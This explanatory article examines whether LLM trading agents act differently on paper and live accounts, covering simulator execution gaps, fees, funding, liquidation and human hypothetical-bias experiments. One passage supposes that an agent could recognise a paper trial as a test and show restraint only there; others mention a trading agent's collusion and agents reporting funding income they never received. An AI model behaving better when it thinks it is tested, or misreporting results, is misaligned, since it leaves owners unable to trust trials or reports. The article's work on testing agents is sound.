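# Paper money and real money: whether AI trading agents behave differently, and how to test for it

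## Paper trading, live trading and the two parts of the gap

A trading agent is a program that decides on and places trades without a human approving each one. The program is now often a large language model, a system trained to generate text, with software tools for reading market data and sending orders. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 such agents routinely held and moved real money in public markets. Owners usually test an agent first by paper trading, in which the agent trades simulated money, normally at live market prices, and its orders never reach the market. In live trading, the orders go to a real market and the owner gains or loses real money. A paper trial is useful only to the extent that it predicts what the agent will do and earn in live trading.

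People who build these agents have raised two different doubts about that. In a 2026 thread on a programmers' forum, a team described a month-old trial in which recent models were day trading in a simulation with realistic fees and margin rules, with instructions to maximise the portfolio's balance over the long term. A commenter asked whether the models knew that the money was not real, and said that in their experience this knowledge affected the models' decisions. The team replied that it did tell the models they were paper trading, and that it might run another session as an A/B test, telling only some of the models. It is unclear whether the team ever ran that test, and the commenter gave no data, so the exchange is only anecdotal evidence.

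In another online discussion, a self-described quantitative trader dismissed a trial that gave five language models $100,000 each in paper money, saying that paper trading leaves out market impact, the price movement an order causes. Someone replied that accounts of that size would hardly move the market. The trader doubted the simulator, while the commenter in the other thread doubted that the agent would make the same decisions with real money. Simply comparing paper profits with live profits doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the simulator and how much from the agent's decisions.

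### Accounts, orders and positions

An account records the cash and assets a trader holds with a broker or an exchange. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a certain quantity of an asset. A market order takes the best price on offer, and a limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept. A fill is a completed execution of an order at a certain price and quantity.

An order can fill at a different price from the one on the screen. Suppose sellers offer 400 shares at $50.00 and another 600 at $50.10. A market order for 1,000 shares uses up both offers and fills at an average price of $50.06. The extra six cents per share is slippage, the difference between the price expected when an order is sent and the price obtained. Here it is 12 basis points (hundredths of one per cent).

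After the fill, the trader has a position. A long position gains when the price rises, and a short position gains when it falls. Leverage is the size of a position divided by the money put up for it. A trader who puts up $1,000 for a $5,000 long position has leverage of five, so a 2% fall in price loses $100, or 10% of the money put up. If losses use up most of that money, the exchange closes the position by force, which is called liquidation. Many trials of AI agents use perpetual futures, which are contracts without an expiry date that follow the price of an asset (often a cryptocurrency) and allow high leverage. At regular intervals, holders on one side of these contracts, long or short, pay those on the other a charge called funding.

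A paper account imitates all this. At Interactive Brokers, a large brokerage, it has the same trading permissions and base currency as the customer's live account. The broker bases the prices of simulated trades on real market prices and sizes, but no trade executes on an exchange or settles at a clearing house. The broker warns in *Paper Trading*, its guide for programmers, that order execution may differ from the live environment.

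### One turn of a language-model agent

A language model runs only when another program, the harness, sends it text. The harness does this on a schedule or when the market meets some condition, and the text includes instructions, prices and current holdings. The model replies, often by calling tools to look something up or draft an order. The harness checks the order against the account's rules and passes it on. After the turn ends, the model has no record of it except what the harness stores and includes in a later input.

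*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) gives the full text of one such turn from a simulated stock market. The agent's instructions were one sentence, which described it as a speculator trying to profit from market inefficiencies. The market data gave a last price of $29.00, the waiting buy and sell orders, recent prices, an expected dividend of $1.40 and an interest rate of 5%. The agent held 10,000 shares and $988,500 in available cash, and it could not borrow or sell short. Its reply divided the dividend by the interest rate to value the share at $28, described the market price as slightly too high, and placed a limit order to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50.

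That input did not explicitly identify the money as simulated, but it listed the round as number four of an infinite series, a detail that would not appear on a brokerage statement. For testing, an account label is anything in the agent's input that indicates, directly or indirectly, whether the account is paper or live. The word "demo" in a web address could be one, and so could a suspiciously round starting balance.

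Most turns end without a trade. Barton and colleagues, whose laboratory runs trading agents for its users, logged 231,638 completed turns and 14,596 fills on one of their two platforms between June and August 2026, or about one fill for every sixteen turns. The agents there ran at intervals of fifteen minutes to four hours, or when a trigger they had set went off. Any difference between paper and live behavior might therefore show up in how often an agent trades, as well as in the size or direction of its orders.

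### What an agent can have at stake

A person's stakes are what he or she stands to gain or lose. A language model owns nothing, so the account's owner bears any loss. Bloomberg's *The Messy, Booming, Unproven World of AI-Powered Day Trading* (2026) describes Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania whose bot decided not to chase a jump in Nvidia's share price. Chasing it would have cost Nesler's portfolio an estimated $10,000 that week.

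A loss can affect the agent only through the text it receives, such as a smaller balance in the next turn's input or a complaint the owner adds to the instructions. Training shapes how the model reacts to such text. The model has learned from a great deal of human writing about money, and its developer may have trained it to be careful with other people's interests. But training is over before the turn begins, so real money can change a decision only if some trace of it gets into the input. If the same model receives exactly the same input on a paper account and on a live one, each possible reply has the same probability on both.

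*Can Large Language Models Trade?* states that language models "do not care about money, unless instructed to do so", and that they follow their instructions even at a loss. All the money in its markets was simulated, so this observation cannot show how the same agents would treat a live account. It does suggest that the wording of the goal has much of the influence on an agent that fear of loss has on a human trader.

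Reports of money won or lost can also change how an agent trades, and they don't always make it more cautious. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a study of collusion by a trading agent, some agents received a memo from management about losses and others a memo about gains. The agents with the loss memo traded more on every trading day, even before the counterparty had approached them. They also acted on the memo without repeating its language, so reading an agent's explanations may not reveal an effect of stakes.

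*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose between safe and risky options, but it takes no position on whether any model treated any of the tasks as having actual consequences. For trading agents, the practical answer is to define belief by the agent's input. An agent "believes" the account is live if its input presents the account as live and nothing else in the input has led it to conclude otherwise.

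### The execution gap and the behavioural gap

Let Y(b, e) be the result when the agent believes b about the account and its orders go through execution of type e, where each can be either paper or live. The result may be a month's profit, or a measure of conduct such as average leverage. The whole difference between a live run and a paper run then splits as follows:

Y(live, live) − Y(paper, paper) = [Y(live, live) − Y(live, paper)] + [Y(live, paper) − Y(paper, paper)]

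The execution gap is the bracket in which belief stays at "live" and only the execution changes. The behavioural gap is the bracket in which execution stays at "paper" and only the belief changes. Y(live, paper) appears in both brackets and cancels when they are added, so the two gaps always sum to the total.

The execution gap arises because simulators fill orders on better terms than a real market would. Another broker, Alpaca, states in its *Paper Trading* documentation that its simulator can fill an order for much more than the quantity available in the market. The paper accounts that Barton and colleagues describe charged no slippage or funding, and liquidated positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange would have. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026) follows trading methods from historical data through paper trading to live trading. It measures such discrepancies by the delay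 between decision and execution, the difference between intended and executed price, and the deviation in the order's value.

An invented example shows how the split works. An agent trades a $10,000 account for a month. When told the account is paper, it buys and sells $70,000 worth of assets in total and makes $600 before costs. When told the account is live, it trades only $30,000 worth and makes $400 before costs. The simulator charges no trading costs, but in the real market, fees and slippage take 1% of the amount traded.

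| | Paper execution | Live execution |
|---|---|---|
| Agent believes "paper" | +$600 | −$100 |
| Agent believes "live" | +$400 | +$100 |

The owner sees $600 in the paper trial and $100 after going live, a shortfall of $500. The execution gap is $100 − $400 = −$300. The behavioural gap is $400 − $600 = −$200, so the agent's new caution seems to have cost the owner $200.

Switching the execution before the belief splits the gap differently. The execution gap becomes −$100 − $600 = −$700, and the behavioural gap becomes $100 − (−$100) = +$200. The total is still −$500, but the same caution now appears to have saved the owner $200. Both calculations are correct, because trading less gives up profit in a simulator where trading is free but avoids costs in a market where trading is expensive. Belief and execution interact because the costs depend on how much the agent trades. If trading in the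 real market had cost either agent a flat $300, both orders would have given −$300 for execution and −$200 for behaviour.

Averaging the two orders would give a behavioural gap of zero in this example and hide a large change in behaviour. It is better to report all four cells where they exist, and to say which execution the behavioural gap refers to. The formula uses paper execution because a tester can fill the cell Y(live, paper) just by running the simulator with an input that presents the account as live. Filling Y(paper, live) would mean letting an agent trade real money while its instructions describe that money as imaginary, and few owners would want to pay for that.

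Behaviour is easier to separate from execution when the measured outcome is a single decision. Researchers can give the agent the same market situation under a paper label and a live label, and record the leverage it chooses. No order has been filled at that point, so any systematic difference comes from the agent's behaviour. Over a longer run, the two are harder to separate because each fill changes the holdings the agent sees on its next turn.

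Deployment records usually contain only two of the four cells, and the market has often changed between them. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026), positions were simulated until 20 July 2026, and 483 real orders followed between 21 July and 27 August. Any difference between the two periods could come from belief, execution or price movements. Barton and colleagues had paper accounts and 5,035 real-money fills on the same platform, but they analysed the agents as one population and did not compare the two. A comparison would have been hard to interpret, since only six of the 19 users put in real money, in trades of between $14 and $2,000, while the paper accounts started with $10,000. Nof1, which ran the Alpha Arena contest between models with real capital, stresses in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* that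 this was live trading, "not a replay or a paper exercise". The contest therefore fills only one cell, which is Y(live, live) if the models took the account to be live.

### Three predictions about behaviour

If Y is the amount of risk an agent takes, such as its leverage, the behavioural gap could plausibly be negative, positive or zero.

An agent may take more risk with simulated money because losses hurt nobody. Its owner would then see larger swings in results during the trial than after going live, and might reject a strategy that would be acceptable with real money. Mikaelson and colleagues offer some indirect support. They had models choose between a sure number of tokens and a coin-flip gamble, then added an explanation tying the tokens to a consequence, such as money for a person or computing hardware for an AI system. Eight of nine models responded to at least one such consequence,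 and eighteen of the twenty statistically reliable shifts were towards the safe option. However, these were one-off choices about tokens, made without market data, positions or trading instructions.

An agent may trade more carefully on paper than with real money, because a paper account looks like a test and a model that recognises a test may behave as it expects the testers to want. This would be worse for an owner than the reverse, since the agent would show restraint in the trial and lose it with real money. Whether models recognise simulations, and how they behave when they do, is a separate empirical question. The prediction also depends on what the model thinks the test is grading. A model that thinks it is in a contest for the highest return has a reason to take more risk on paper, and its behaviour would then look just like that of a model that takes more risk because no real money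 is at stake.

Whether the money is labelled paper or real may make no difference to the agent's decision. GPT-5.6 did not respond to any of the consequences that Mikaelson and colleagues attached to the tokens, although it became more cautious when they raised the dollar amounts in a gamble. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing the payment scheme from the prompt lowered a score for the consistency of GPT's risky choices by only 0.004, on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent. But a model can be equally consistent at two different levels of risk, so this result does not show whether GPT's caution changed.

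A more mundane reason to expect no difference is that the harness constrains the agent. On the platform that Barton and colleagues studied, owners set their agents' risk appetite on a scale from one to five, and each step up raised leverage by about 0.4. When owners specified leverage in their written instructions, the agents followed it closely. Median leverage stayed at five in both calm and turbulent markets. If owners' settings fix position size that firmly, an account label can change little except perhaps what the agent trades and when.

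## How simulated and real markets fill the same order

In live trading, an exchange and other traders determine whether an order fills and at what price. In paper trading, a program called a paper engine works this out from market data. Interactive Brokers' *I Received an Execution in my Paper Trader Account* explains that the engine has to stand in for the exchange. Its fills do not show what the real market would have done.

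Suppose an agent with a $10,000 account decides to open a $5,000 long position in a perpetual future. It commits $1,000 of the account as margin, so the position has 5x leverage.

### The price, the checks and the queue

The price an agent saw may be out of date by the time its order arrives. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had language models trade on prediction markets, where contracts pay out if a stated event happens. Its harness fetched prices at the start of each cycle, and the market could move while a model was researching. Alpaca matches a paper order against the best price available when the order comes in, so its simulator reflects price changes that happen while a model is deciding. The simulator does not include slippage from latency, the further delay in transmitting an order.

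A buyer in a live market pays at least the lowest price any seller is asking. On DXAP, one of the two platforms that Barton and colleagues studied, the paper engine instead filled orders at the live mark price with no slippage. Hyperliquid, the cryptocurrency exchange whose contracts DXAP's agents traded, calculates this reference price from prices on other exchanges and its own order book, according to Hyperliquid's *Liquidations*. Nobody has to be selling at that price, so a simulated buyer who gets it usually saves part of the gap between buying and selling prices, as well as any slippage.

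The exchange may also refuse the order. Hyperliquid's *Error responses* lists the reasons, which include a value below $10, too little margin and a price too far from outside prices. The exchange can also reject an order that would push total outstanding contracts past a cap. A simulator can reproduce the $10 rule with one line of code, but to apply the cap it needs data on what everyone else in the market holds.

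An agent's limit order may have to wait in a queue. Hyperliquid's *Order book* describes matching by price and then by time, so an earlier order at the same price goes first. Within each batch of actions, the exchange processes cancellations before new orders that could trade, so an offer the agent saw can disappear just before the exchange reaches the agent's order. The exchange also checks the margin behind a waiting order when the trader places it and again when it trades.

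Alpaca's simulator doesn't model an order's place in the queue. A waiting buy order in a paper account fills only when the lowest selling price falls to the order's limit. In the real market, an order at the front of the queue could fill earlier, as soon as someone sells to the waiting buyers, while an order at the back might wait through several such sales.

### Finding someone to trade with

A live order also needs someone willing to take the other side. In *Prediction Arena*, six models traded with real money on two prediction-market exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Four newer models traded on paper at live market prices for the last three days. The paper orders were filled unconditionally, while the live models often had orders rejected because no contracts were available at their price.

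The live models could have trouble closing a position as well as opening one. On Kalshi, an agent closes a position by buying the opposite side of the contract, which again requires a counterparty. The harness did not yet support limit orders that wait for a match, so an order with no immediate counterparty failed.

Zhang and colleagues give this difference as one reason not to compare the two groups' returns. The groups also contained different models, so the project can't show how much the guaranteed fills added to returns. The effect may be larger than the number of rejections suggests. If an agent correctly spots an underpriced contract, other traders have probably spotted it too, and the offers may be gone when the order arrives. The agent's best trades could then be the ones most often rejected in a live market.

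A counterparty sometimes takes only part of an order. Capital.com, a broker, says in *What's the difference between a demo and a live trading account?* that demo orders may fill at the displayed price, while larger live orders may fill at several prices or only in part. Interactive Brokers simulates fills using only the top of the order book, where the best prices are. HaasOnline, which sells trading bots, gives the example of a simulated $100,000 purchase that fills entirely at the displayed price.

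Alpaca's simulator partially fills orders at random, 10% of the time, regardless of the quantity available. This can make paper trading slower than live trading. In *Paper Trading market orders fill delay*, a thread on Alpaca's forum, a customer complained that a simulated market order had taken almost five minutes. A reply, apparently from an Alpaca employee, explained that the simulator produces more partial fills than the real market so that users can test how their programs handle them. In a one-day sample, live orders took a median of 7 milliseconds to fill and a mean of 195 milliseconds. The reply added that partially filled paper orders got about the same average price as those filled immediately. The delay could still change the behavior of an agent that waits for confirmation before acting again.

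### Fees and funding

The account pays a fee after each fill. Hyperliquid's *Fees* lists the standard rate for small traders as 4.5 basis points for an order that trades immediately and 1.5 for one that waits in the book. DXAP's paper engine charged 4.5 basis points at first, then 14.5 and later 5.5. These rates were no lower than Hyperliquid's standard rate for immediate trades, but two agents that paper traded on DXAP in different weeks could have paid very different fees.

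At 5.5 basis points, the fee on the $5,000 order is $2.75, and the agent pays about the same when it closes the position. The table adds an assumed slippage of 5 basis points each way for the live order. It also assumes that the market price is the same at opening and closing.

| | Paper fill without slippage | Live fill with assumed slippage |
|---|---|---|
| Fees, opening and closing | $5.50 | $5.50 |
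| Slippage, opening and closing | $0.00 | $5.00 |
| Total cost | $5.50 | $10.50 |
| Price rise needed to break even | 0.11% | 0.21% |

Five dollars is a small loss on one trade, but an agent that opened and closed ten such positions a day would lose an extra $50 a day, or 15% of its $10,000 account over thirty days. The missing slippage would hardly affect an agent that traded once a week.

The simulator omits gains as well as costs. Alpaca's paper accounts leave out regulatory fees and the charge for borrowing shares to sell short, which makes results look better. They also leave out dividends and price improvement (a fill at a better price than the one quoted), so they understate what some live accounts would earn.

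Perpetual futures add funding to these costs. Hyperliquid's *Funding* sets the rate for an eight-hour period as

F = P + clamp(0.01% − P, −0.05%, +0.05%)

where P is the premium, the percentage by which the contract's price exceeds the price of the underlying asset. The clamp limits the value in brackets to between −0.05% and +0.05%. Traders pay one eighth of F every hour. When F is positive, holders of long positions pay holders of short ones, and when it is negative the payment goes the other way.

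If the premium is zero, F is 0.01%, and the agent's $5,000 long position costs about six cents an hour, or $1.50 a day. Over a week, funding comes to $10.50, as much as all the trading costs in the live column of the table. If the premium is 1%, F rises to 0.95% and the position costs almost $6 an hour. Hyperliquid caps funding at 4% an hour, which would be $200 on this position.

DXAP's paper engine charged no funding. Around mid-August 2026, the platform's agents typically held a position for about two hours, so at the basic rate they would have saved about twelve cents per $5,000 position. Agents that held for days would have saved far more. About 78% of new positions in that period were long, and long positions pay funding when the rate is at its basic level, so leaving funding out probably inflated the fleet's overall results.

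### How far the price can fall before liquidation

The exchange requires an account to keep a minimum amount behind each position, known as the maintenance margin. Let L be the leverage and m the maintenance margin as a fraction of the position's current value. On a position that starts at value N, the trader puts up N/L. After the price falls by a fraction d, N/L − Nd of that money is left, and the exchange requires mN(1 − d). Liquidation begins when the two are equal, which gives

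d = (1/L − m)/(1 − m)

This matches Hyperliquid's formula for a long position whose margin is held separately from the rest of the account. It leaves out fees and funding, which would bring liquidation slightly closer.

DXAP's paper engine used m = 0.4% for every asset. Hyperliquid sets m at half the margin a trader must put up at maximum leverage. The maximum leverage depends on the asset and, for very large positions, on size. With the limits that Hyperliquid's *Margin tiers* lists for the main coins, the formula gives the following falls for the agent's position at 5x leverage.

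| Rule | Maintenance margin (m) | Price fall that liquidates the position |
|---|---|---|
| DXAP paper engine | 0.4% | 19.7% |
| Hyperliquid, Bitcoin (maximum leverage 40) | 1.25% | 19.0% |
| Hyperliquid, Ether (maximum 25) | 2% | 18.4% |
| Hyperliquid, Dogecoin and similar coins (maximum 10) | 5% | 15.8% |
| Hyperliquid, an asset with a maximum of 5 | 10% | 11.1% |

The simulator's leniency depended heavily on the asset. Barton and colleagues estimate that it liquidated positions about twice as late as the exchange. This is nearly right for a position at leverage five in an asset whose maximum leverage is five, which could survive a fall 1.8 times as large in the simulator. For a Bitcoin position at the same leverage, the two liquidation thresholds are less than one percentage point apart. At leverage 40, Bitcoin's maximum, a fall of 1.3% would trigger liquidation on the exchange, compared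 with 2.1% in the simulator. The simulator was therefore most lenient with agents that traded close to the leverage limit.

The cost of a liquidation also depends on the market. Hyperliquid first tries to close the position with market orders, and the trader keeps any margin left. If that fails and the account's equity drops below two thirds of the maintenance margin, a vault run by the exchange takes over the position and its remaining margin. A simulator that always closes the position at the calculated price omits this second, more expensive outcome.

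A test environment can also be stricter than the real one. On Hyperliquid's test network, the maximum leverage for an Ether position above $20,000 is 10x. In the real market, it stays at 25x up to $100 million. The lower maximum implies a higher maintenance margin, so a large Ether position could be liquidated sooner on the test network.

### Market impact and small accounts

In the earlier slippage example, an order for 1,000 shares used up both offers on the market. The market impact outlasts the order because the next buyer faces a higher price, as does the agent on its next turn. A $5,000 order would have bought only 100 shares, a quarter of the cheaper offer, and left the price unchanged. In a simulator that doesn't check quantities, the agent could repeatedly buy 1,000 shares at the cheaper price of $50.00 because its orders never remove the offers from the market data.

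Small accounts therefore reveal little about market impact. Zhang and colleagues gave each model $10,000 and judged their positions too small, relative to what the markets could absorb, to influence prices. An owner who tests a strategy with a small live account and then puts in a hundred times as much money may face a cost that neither the paper trial nor the small live one could have shown. Even small orders can go unfilled, as happened to the live models in *Prediction Arena* when nobody would trade at their price.

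Many small accounts may also act together. On DX Terminal Pro, the other platform that Barton and colleagues studied, every agent used the same model and traded real cryptocurrency. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within a single hour. A paper-trading engine that filled each order at the quoted price would have left out the effect of the other buyers' orders on that price.

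### How fills change the next decision

Each fill alters what the agent reads on its next turn. Suppose two identical agents open the $5,000 position in an asset whose maximum leverage is five, one through DXAP's paper engine and the other on Hyperliquid. Their inputs don't show whether the money is real. The price falls by 12% and then recovers. The paper position survives, and its agent next reads that it is roughly back where it started. Hyperliquid closes the live position once the price has fallen 11.1%, at a loss of about $556 before fees and slippage. That agent next reads a smaller balance and a record of a liquidation. If it then trades less, it would have done the same after reading that record in a paper account, but an observer might conclude that real money has made it cautious.

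The harness can strengthen this feedback. In *Prediction Arena*, each model's input included its recent gains and losses and a summary of losing patterns to avoid and winning patterns to repeat. Zhang and colleagues note that it is hard to give a model feedback on a correct decision when the order could not be filled. A paper agent would have made the trade, earned the profit and been given an example to repeat, while a live agent with the same idea might only have had its order rejected.

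Even the rejection may not reach the agent clearly. In one comparison by Barton and colleagues, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the software reported delivering them successfully. An early misunderstanding can then persist in an agent's stored notes. One agent on DXAP opened 31 of its 32 positions under strategy text that had already been deleted from its settings, and it was still citing that text three weeks after the deletion.

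Small initial differences can lead to quite different results. Barton and colleagues ran pairs of agents with identical instructions on schedules fifteen minutes apart. One pair ended at −$88 and +$21, another at +$17 and −$38, and a third at +$9 and −$75. Fills were only one cause, since the agents also saw different prices and a language model can answer the same input differently each time. But all of these differences could arise without the agents holding different beliefs about the account.

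On DXAP, an agent's recent profit and loss influenced its leverage far less than the owner's risk setting did. Profit and loss could still affect which asset the agent chose or when it closed a position, and a smaller balance limits what the agent can buy regardless of its settings.

The execution gap defined earlier therefore includes changes in the agent's decisions as well as differences in price and cost. Even if an agent holds the same belief about whether the market is real in both settings, its behaviour can differ after the first fill. Over time the fills may also change that belief, because a perpetual-futures account that never pays or receives funding is a clue that the market is simulated. Some agents on DXAP seem to have missed that clue, since they reported funding income that the paper engine had never paid them.

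## How real stakes change the choices of people and human traders

In economics, hypothetical bias is the difference between the choices people make for imagined payoffs and those they make for real ones. It is the closest human counterpart to the behavioural gap. An experimenter can measure it by offering two groups the same options and changing only whether the payoffs are real, so there is no execution gap to separate out.

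### Ten choices between two lotteries

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, devised a test that other economists have since used widely. In each of ten rows, participants choose between a safe option, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky option, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of getting the larger payoff is the same for both options, starting at 10% in the first row and rising by ten percentage points per row to 100% in the tenth.

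In the fifth row the chance is 50%, so the average payoffs are

Safe: 0.5 × $2.00 + 0.5 × $1.60 = $1.80

Risky: 0.5 × $3.85 + 0.5 × $0.10 = $1.975

Someone who cares only about the average payoff takes the safe option in the first four rows, where it pays more on average, and the risky option from the fifth row on. A person who still chooses the safe option in the fifth row gives up about 18 cents on average to avoid the risk of ending up with ten cents. The number of safe choices therefore measures risk aversion, and four is the neutral score.

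Holt and Laury gave the list to 212 students and business-school staff, first with these small payoffs in cash. They then multiplied every payoff by 20, 50 or 90. Some participants faced the larger payoffs only as imaginary sums, some only as real money, and the rest faced both. When the payoffs were multiplied by 90, the safe option paid $180 or $144, and the risky option paid $346.50 or $9. One randomly drawn row determined what each person received.

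| Payoffs multiplied by | Safe choices, small payoffs in cash | Safe choices, large imaginary payoffs | Safe choices, large payoffs in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (175 people) | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 (19 people) | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 (18 people) | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Making real payoffs ninety times larger raised the average number of safe choices by almost two, while the same increase in imaginary payoffs left the average unchanged. Six of the eighteen people offered the highest real payoffs avoided any chance of receiving only $9, choosing the risky option only in the last row, where it was certain to pay more. Of the 93 people who made both imaginary and real choices at twenty times the original payoffs, 44 were more cautious with real money and seven were less cautious. Holt and Laury concluded that people cannot imagine how they would behave with a lot of money at stake and usually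 underestimate their own caution.

The order of the tasks weakened this conclusion. Almost everyone had already gone through the list at least once before choosing for large sums in cash, and the economist Glenn Harrison and colleagues found in their own experiment that such practice exaggerated the effect. Holt and Laury therefore ran a new experiment, reported in a second paper, *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2005), in which 168 students each saw only one version of the list. The average number of safe choices rose from 5.7 for small payoffs to 6.7 for payoffs twenty times larger when the money was real, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 when it was imaginary. Real money still changed choices at the larger stakes, but for payoffs of a few dollars, paid and unpaid students chose almost identically. A test with trivial sums could therefore miss a difference that matters in a larger account.

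All of these lotteries offered gains, but Laury also reports an experiment that included losses. When the payoffs were imaginary, more than half of the people who avoided risk over gains took risks to escape a loss. With cash, the most common pattern was to avoid risk in both cases, although people were still noticeably less cautious about losses than about gains. Traders often face a similar choice between accepting a loss and holding a losing position in the hope that it recovers. If the laboratory result carries over, people would hold losing positions longer on paper accounts than with their own money.

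### What payment usually changes

Payment affects some kinds of task more than others. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that compared people who were paid nothing, a little or a lot for their performance. Payment helped most where more effort produced better results. In one memory experiment, participants recalled 55% of the words worth five cents and 18% of those worth one cent, and their pupils widened slightly more for the higher sum.

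Payment sometimes made people perform worse. In another experiment, students predicted from grades which of their peers had won honours, and the experimenters gave them a formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid students mostly followed it and got 66% right, while paid students relied more on their own judgement and got 63% right. A trader who overrides a tested rule because real money is at stake could do worse for the same reason.

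Camerer and Hogarth found that in market trading, bargaining and choices among gambles, paying people more usually left the average response unchanged but often reduced the spread of responses. Where the average did change, people presented themselves as more generous and more willing to take risks when no money was at stake. They invited readers to treat their informal review as an informed essay rather than a statistical synthesis.

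Many of the 74 studies compared low pay with high pay, which doesn't test whether having any money at stake matters. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, counted 36 studies in the review that compared no payment with some payment. In 26 of them, the average or typical answer changed on at least one measure. Camerer and Hogarth had also noticed that going from no payment to some payment matters more often than further increases. Moving from a paper account to a live one is the same kind of change, so the general finding of "no effect on the average" is less reassuring for traders than it sounds.

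In *Risk Aversion and Information Acquisition Across Real and Hypothetical Settings*, Taylor (2012) tested whether hypothetical bias arises because people pay less attention when nothing depends on their answer. Software recorded which probabilities and payoffs each participant looked at, and for how long. People spent about as much time on imaginary choices as on real ones and looked up about as much information. They also took about as much risk on average, but this average hid a difference between participants. Those who did better on a short reasoning test took more risk than the others when the money was imaginary, but not when it was real. Taylor suggests that they treated an imaginary choice as a puzzle and looked for the option with the highest average payoff.

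### Very large stakes

Some economists have argued that people make inconsistent choices in experiments because the sums are too small to bother about. Expected utility theory, one standard of consistency, assumes that a person assigns a value to each possible outcome, weights it by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais constructed a pair of choices in which he expected people to violate this rule, especially if the prizes were large compared with their wealth.

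The first choice is between a certain prize of X and a gamble with an 89% chance of X, a 10% chance of 5X and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of X and a 10% chance of 5X. If winning nothing has a value of zero, the theory recommends the certain prize in the first choice when

u(X) > 0.89u(X) + 0.10u(5X)

Subtracting 0.89u(X) from both sides leaves 0.11u(X) > 0.10u(5X), which is the condition for preferring the smaller prize in the second choice. A consistent person therefore takes the safer option both times or the riskier one both times. Many people instead take the certain prize in the first choice and gamble on the larger prize in the second.

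Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, gave these choices to 955 university students in Nairobi. In the low-stakes version, X was 100 Kenyan shillings, about 80 US cents. In the high-stakes version, it was 10,000 shillings, and the larger prize of 50,000 shillings was worth four to five months of a typical participant's income. Students playing for real money made only one of the two choices, so that each decision counted in full. Those playing for imaginary money made both. The share taking the safer option was as follows:

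| Stakes | Safer option in the first choice | Safer option in the second choice | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, imaginary | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 |
| Low, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 |
| High, imaginary | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 |
| High, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 |

If everyone obeyed expected utility theory, the two shares would be equal apart from chance, so the last column shows how far the group departed from it. (Discrepancies of a tenth of a point are due to rounding.) Raising real stakes a hundredfold made the students more cautious, but it also increased the departure from 9.8 to 24.1 points.

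The direction of hypothetical bias also depended on the size of the prize. At low stakes, students were more cautious with imaginary money than with real money. At high stakes, they were less cautious with imaginary money, although only the difference in the second choice was statistically reliable.

Gneezy and colleagues recommend that researchers who cannot afford large real stakes ask about large imaginary ones as well as paying small real ones. In Nairobi, the share of safe choices with large real stakes was much closer to the share with large imaginary stakes than to the share with small real ones. The evidence is weaker for the departure from expected utility theory. The result with large imaginary stakes was 6.7 points away from the result with large real stakes, and the result with small real stakes was 14.4 points away, but these two gaps did not differ reliably.

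In Holt and Laury's lottery list, by contrast, even the largest imaginary payoffs made people no more cautious than small cash payments did. *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* takes their results to mean that neither questionnaires nor small payments predict behaviour at high stakes well. The Nairobi experiment used a different task and population, and its lotteries included a guaranteed prize that could become more attractive as it grew. Neither experiment gives a general rule for converting imaginary choices into real ones.

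High stakes seem to increase how long people think more than how well they think. In the same Nairobi laboratory, Enke and colleagues (2023) gave people tasks that tend to produce reasoning errors. According to Gneezy and colleagues, very high stakes increased the time people spent by 40% but improved their answers only slightly or not at all. In the Allais experiment, a large imaginary prize was enough to slow people down. The median student spent 136 seconds on the first decision when the stakes were large and imaginary, 137 seconds when they were large and real, and 118 seconds when they were small and real.

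### Generosity, and whether people believe the label

Experiments on giving test generosity rather than caution. In a dictator game, one person decides how to split a sum of money with a stranger, who has no say. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, had 1,195 people in the United Kingdom decide online how to split £1. They paid everyone in one group, one person in ten in another, and nobody in a third, which they told that the payments were hypothetical.

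All three groups gave away about 42% on average. The unpaid group's answers were less spread out than those of either paid group, the reverse of the pattern Camerer and Hogarth had described. More unpaid people split the money equally, and slightly fewer gave all of it away. When giving costs nothing, an equal split may be the obvious answer. Traders in a paper account could also behave more uniformly if, with no money at risk, they all followed the same textbook rule.

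The average did change when the researchers repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 new participants. People who were certain to be paid gave away an average of £1.57, compared with £2.05 in the unpaid group. Those with a one-in-ten chance of being paid gave £2.12, close to the unpaid average. As in the lottery experiments, real money had an effect only when the sum was larger. The size of the sum may not be the only reason for the difference, though, because the two experiments took place four years apart and the first included other tasks before the dictator game.

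The researchers then asked whether people had understood that no money was at stake. They gave 299 new participants one of three instructions and asked how likely it was that anyone would receive money from the task. Among those who read that payments were hypothetical, fewer than 30% were sure that nobody would be paid, and the average estimate was a 30% chance of payment. The average estimate was 40% among those told to "imagine" the decision. Among those told plainly that the money was not real, it was 10%, and 70% expected no payment at all.

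The wording also affected behaviour. Participants who read that the money was not real gave away £2.03 on average, while those who read that it was hypothetical gave £1.64, even though neither group could earn anything. People who were nearly certain of payment gave less than the others, but there were only 24 of them and the difference could easily have been chance. The study does not show how much belief itself contributed. Experimenters who change a label and attribute the result to a change in belief therefore need to ask participants what they believe, as well as record what they read.

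### Why equal averages are not enough

Fitzgerald argues that the effect of a treatment may depend on the stakes even when average behaviour is the same with real and imaginary money. Since most experiments are meant to measure such an effect, matching averages don't show that researchers can use imaginary money in every experiment.

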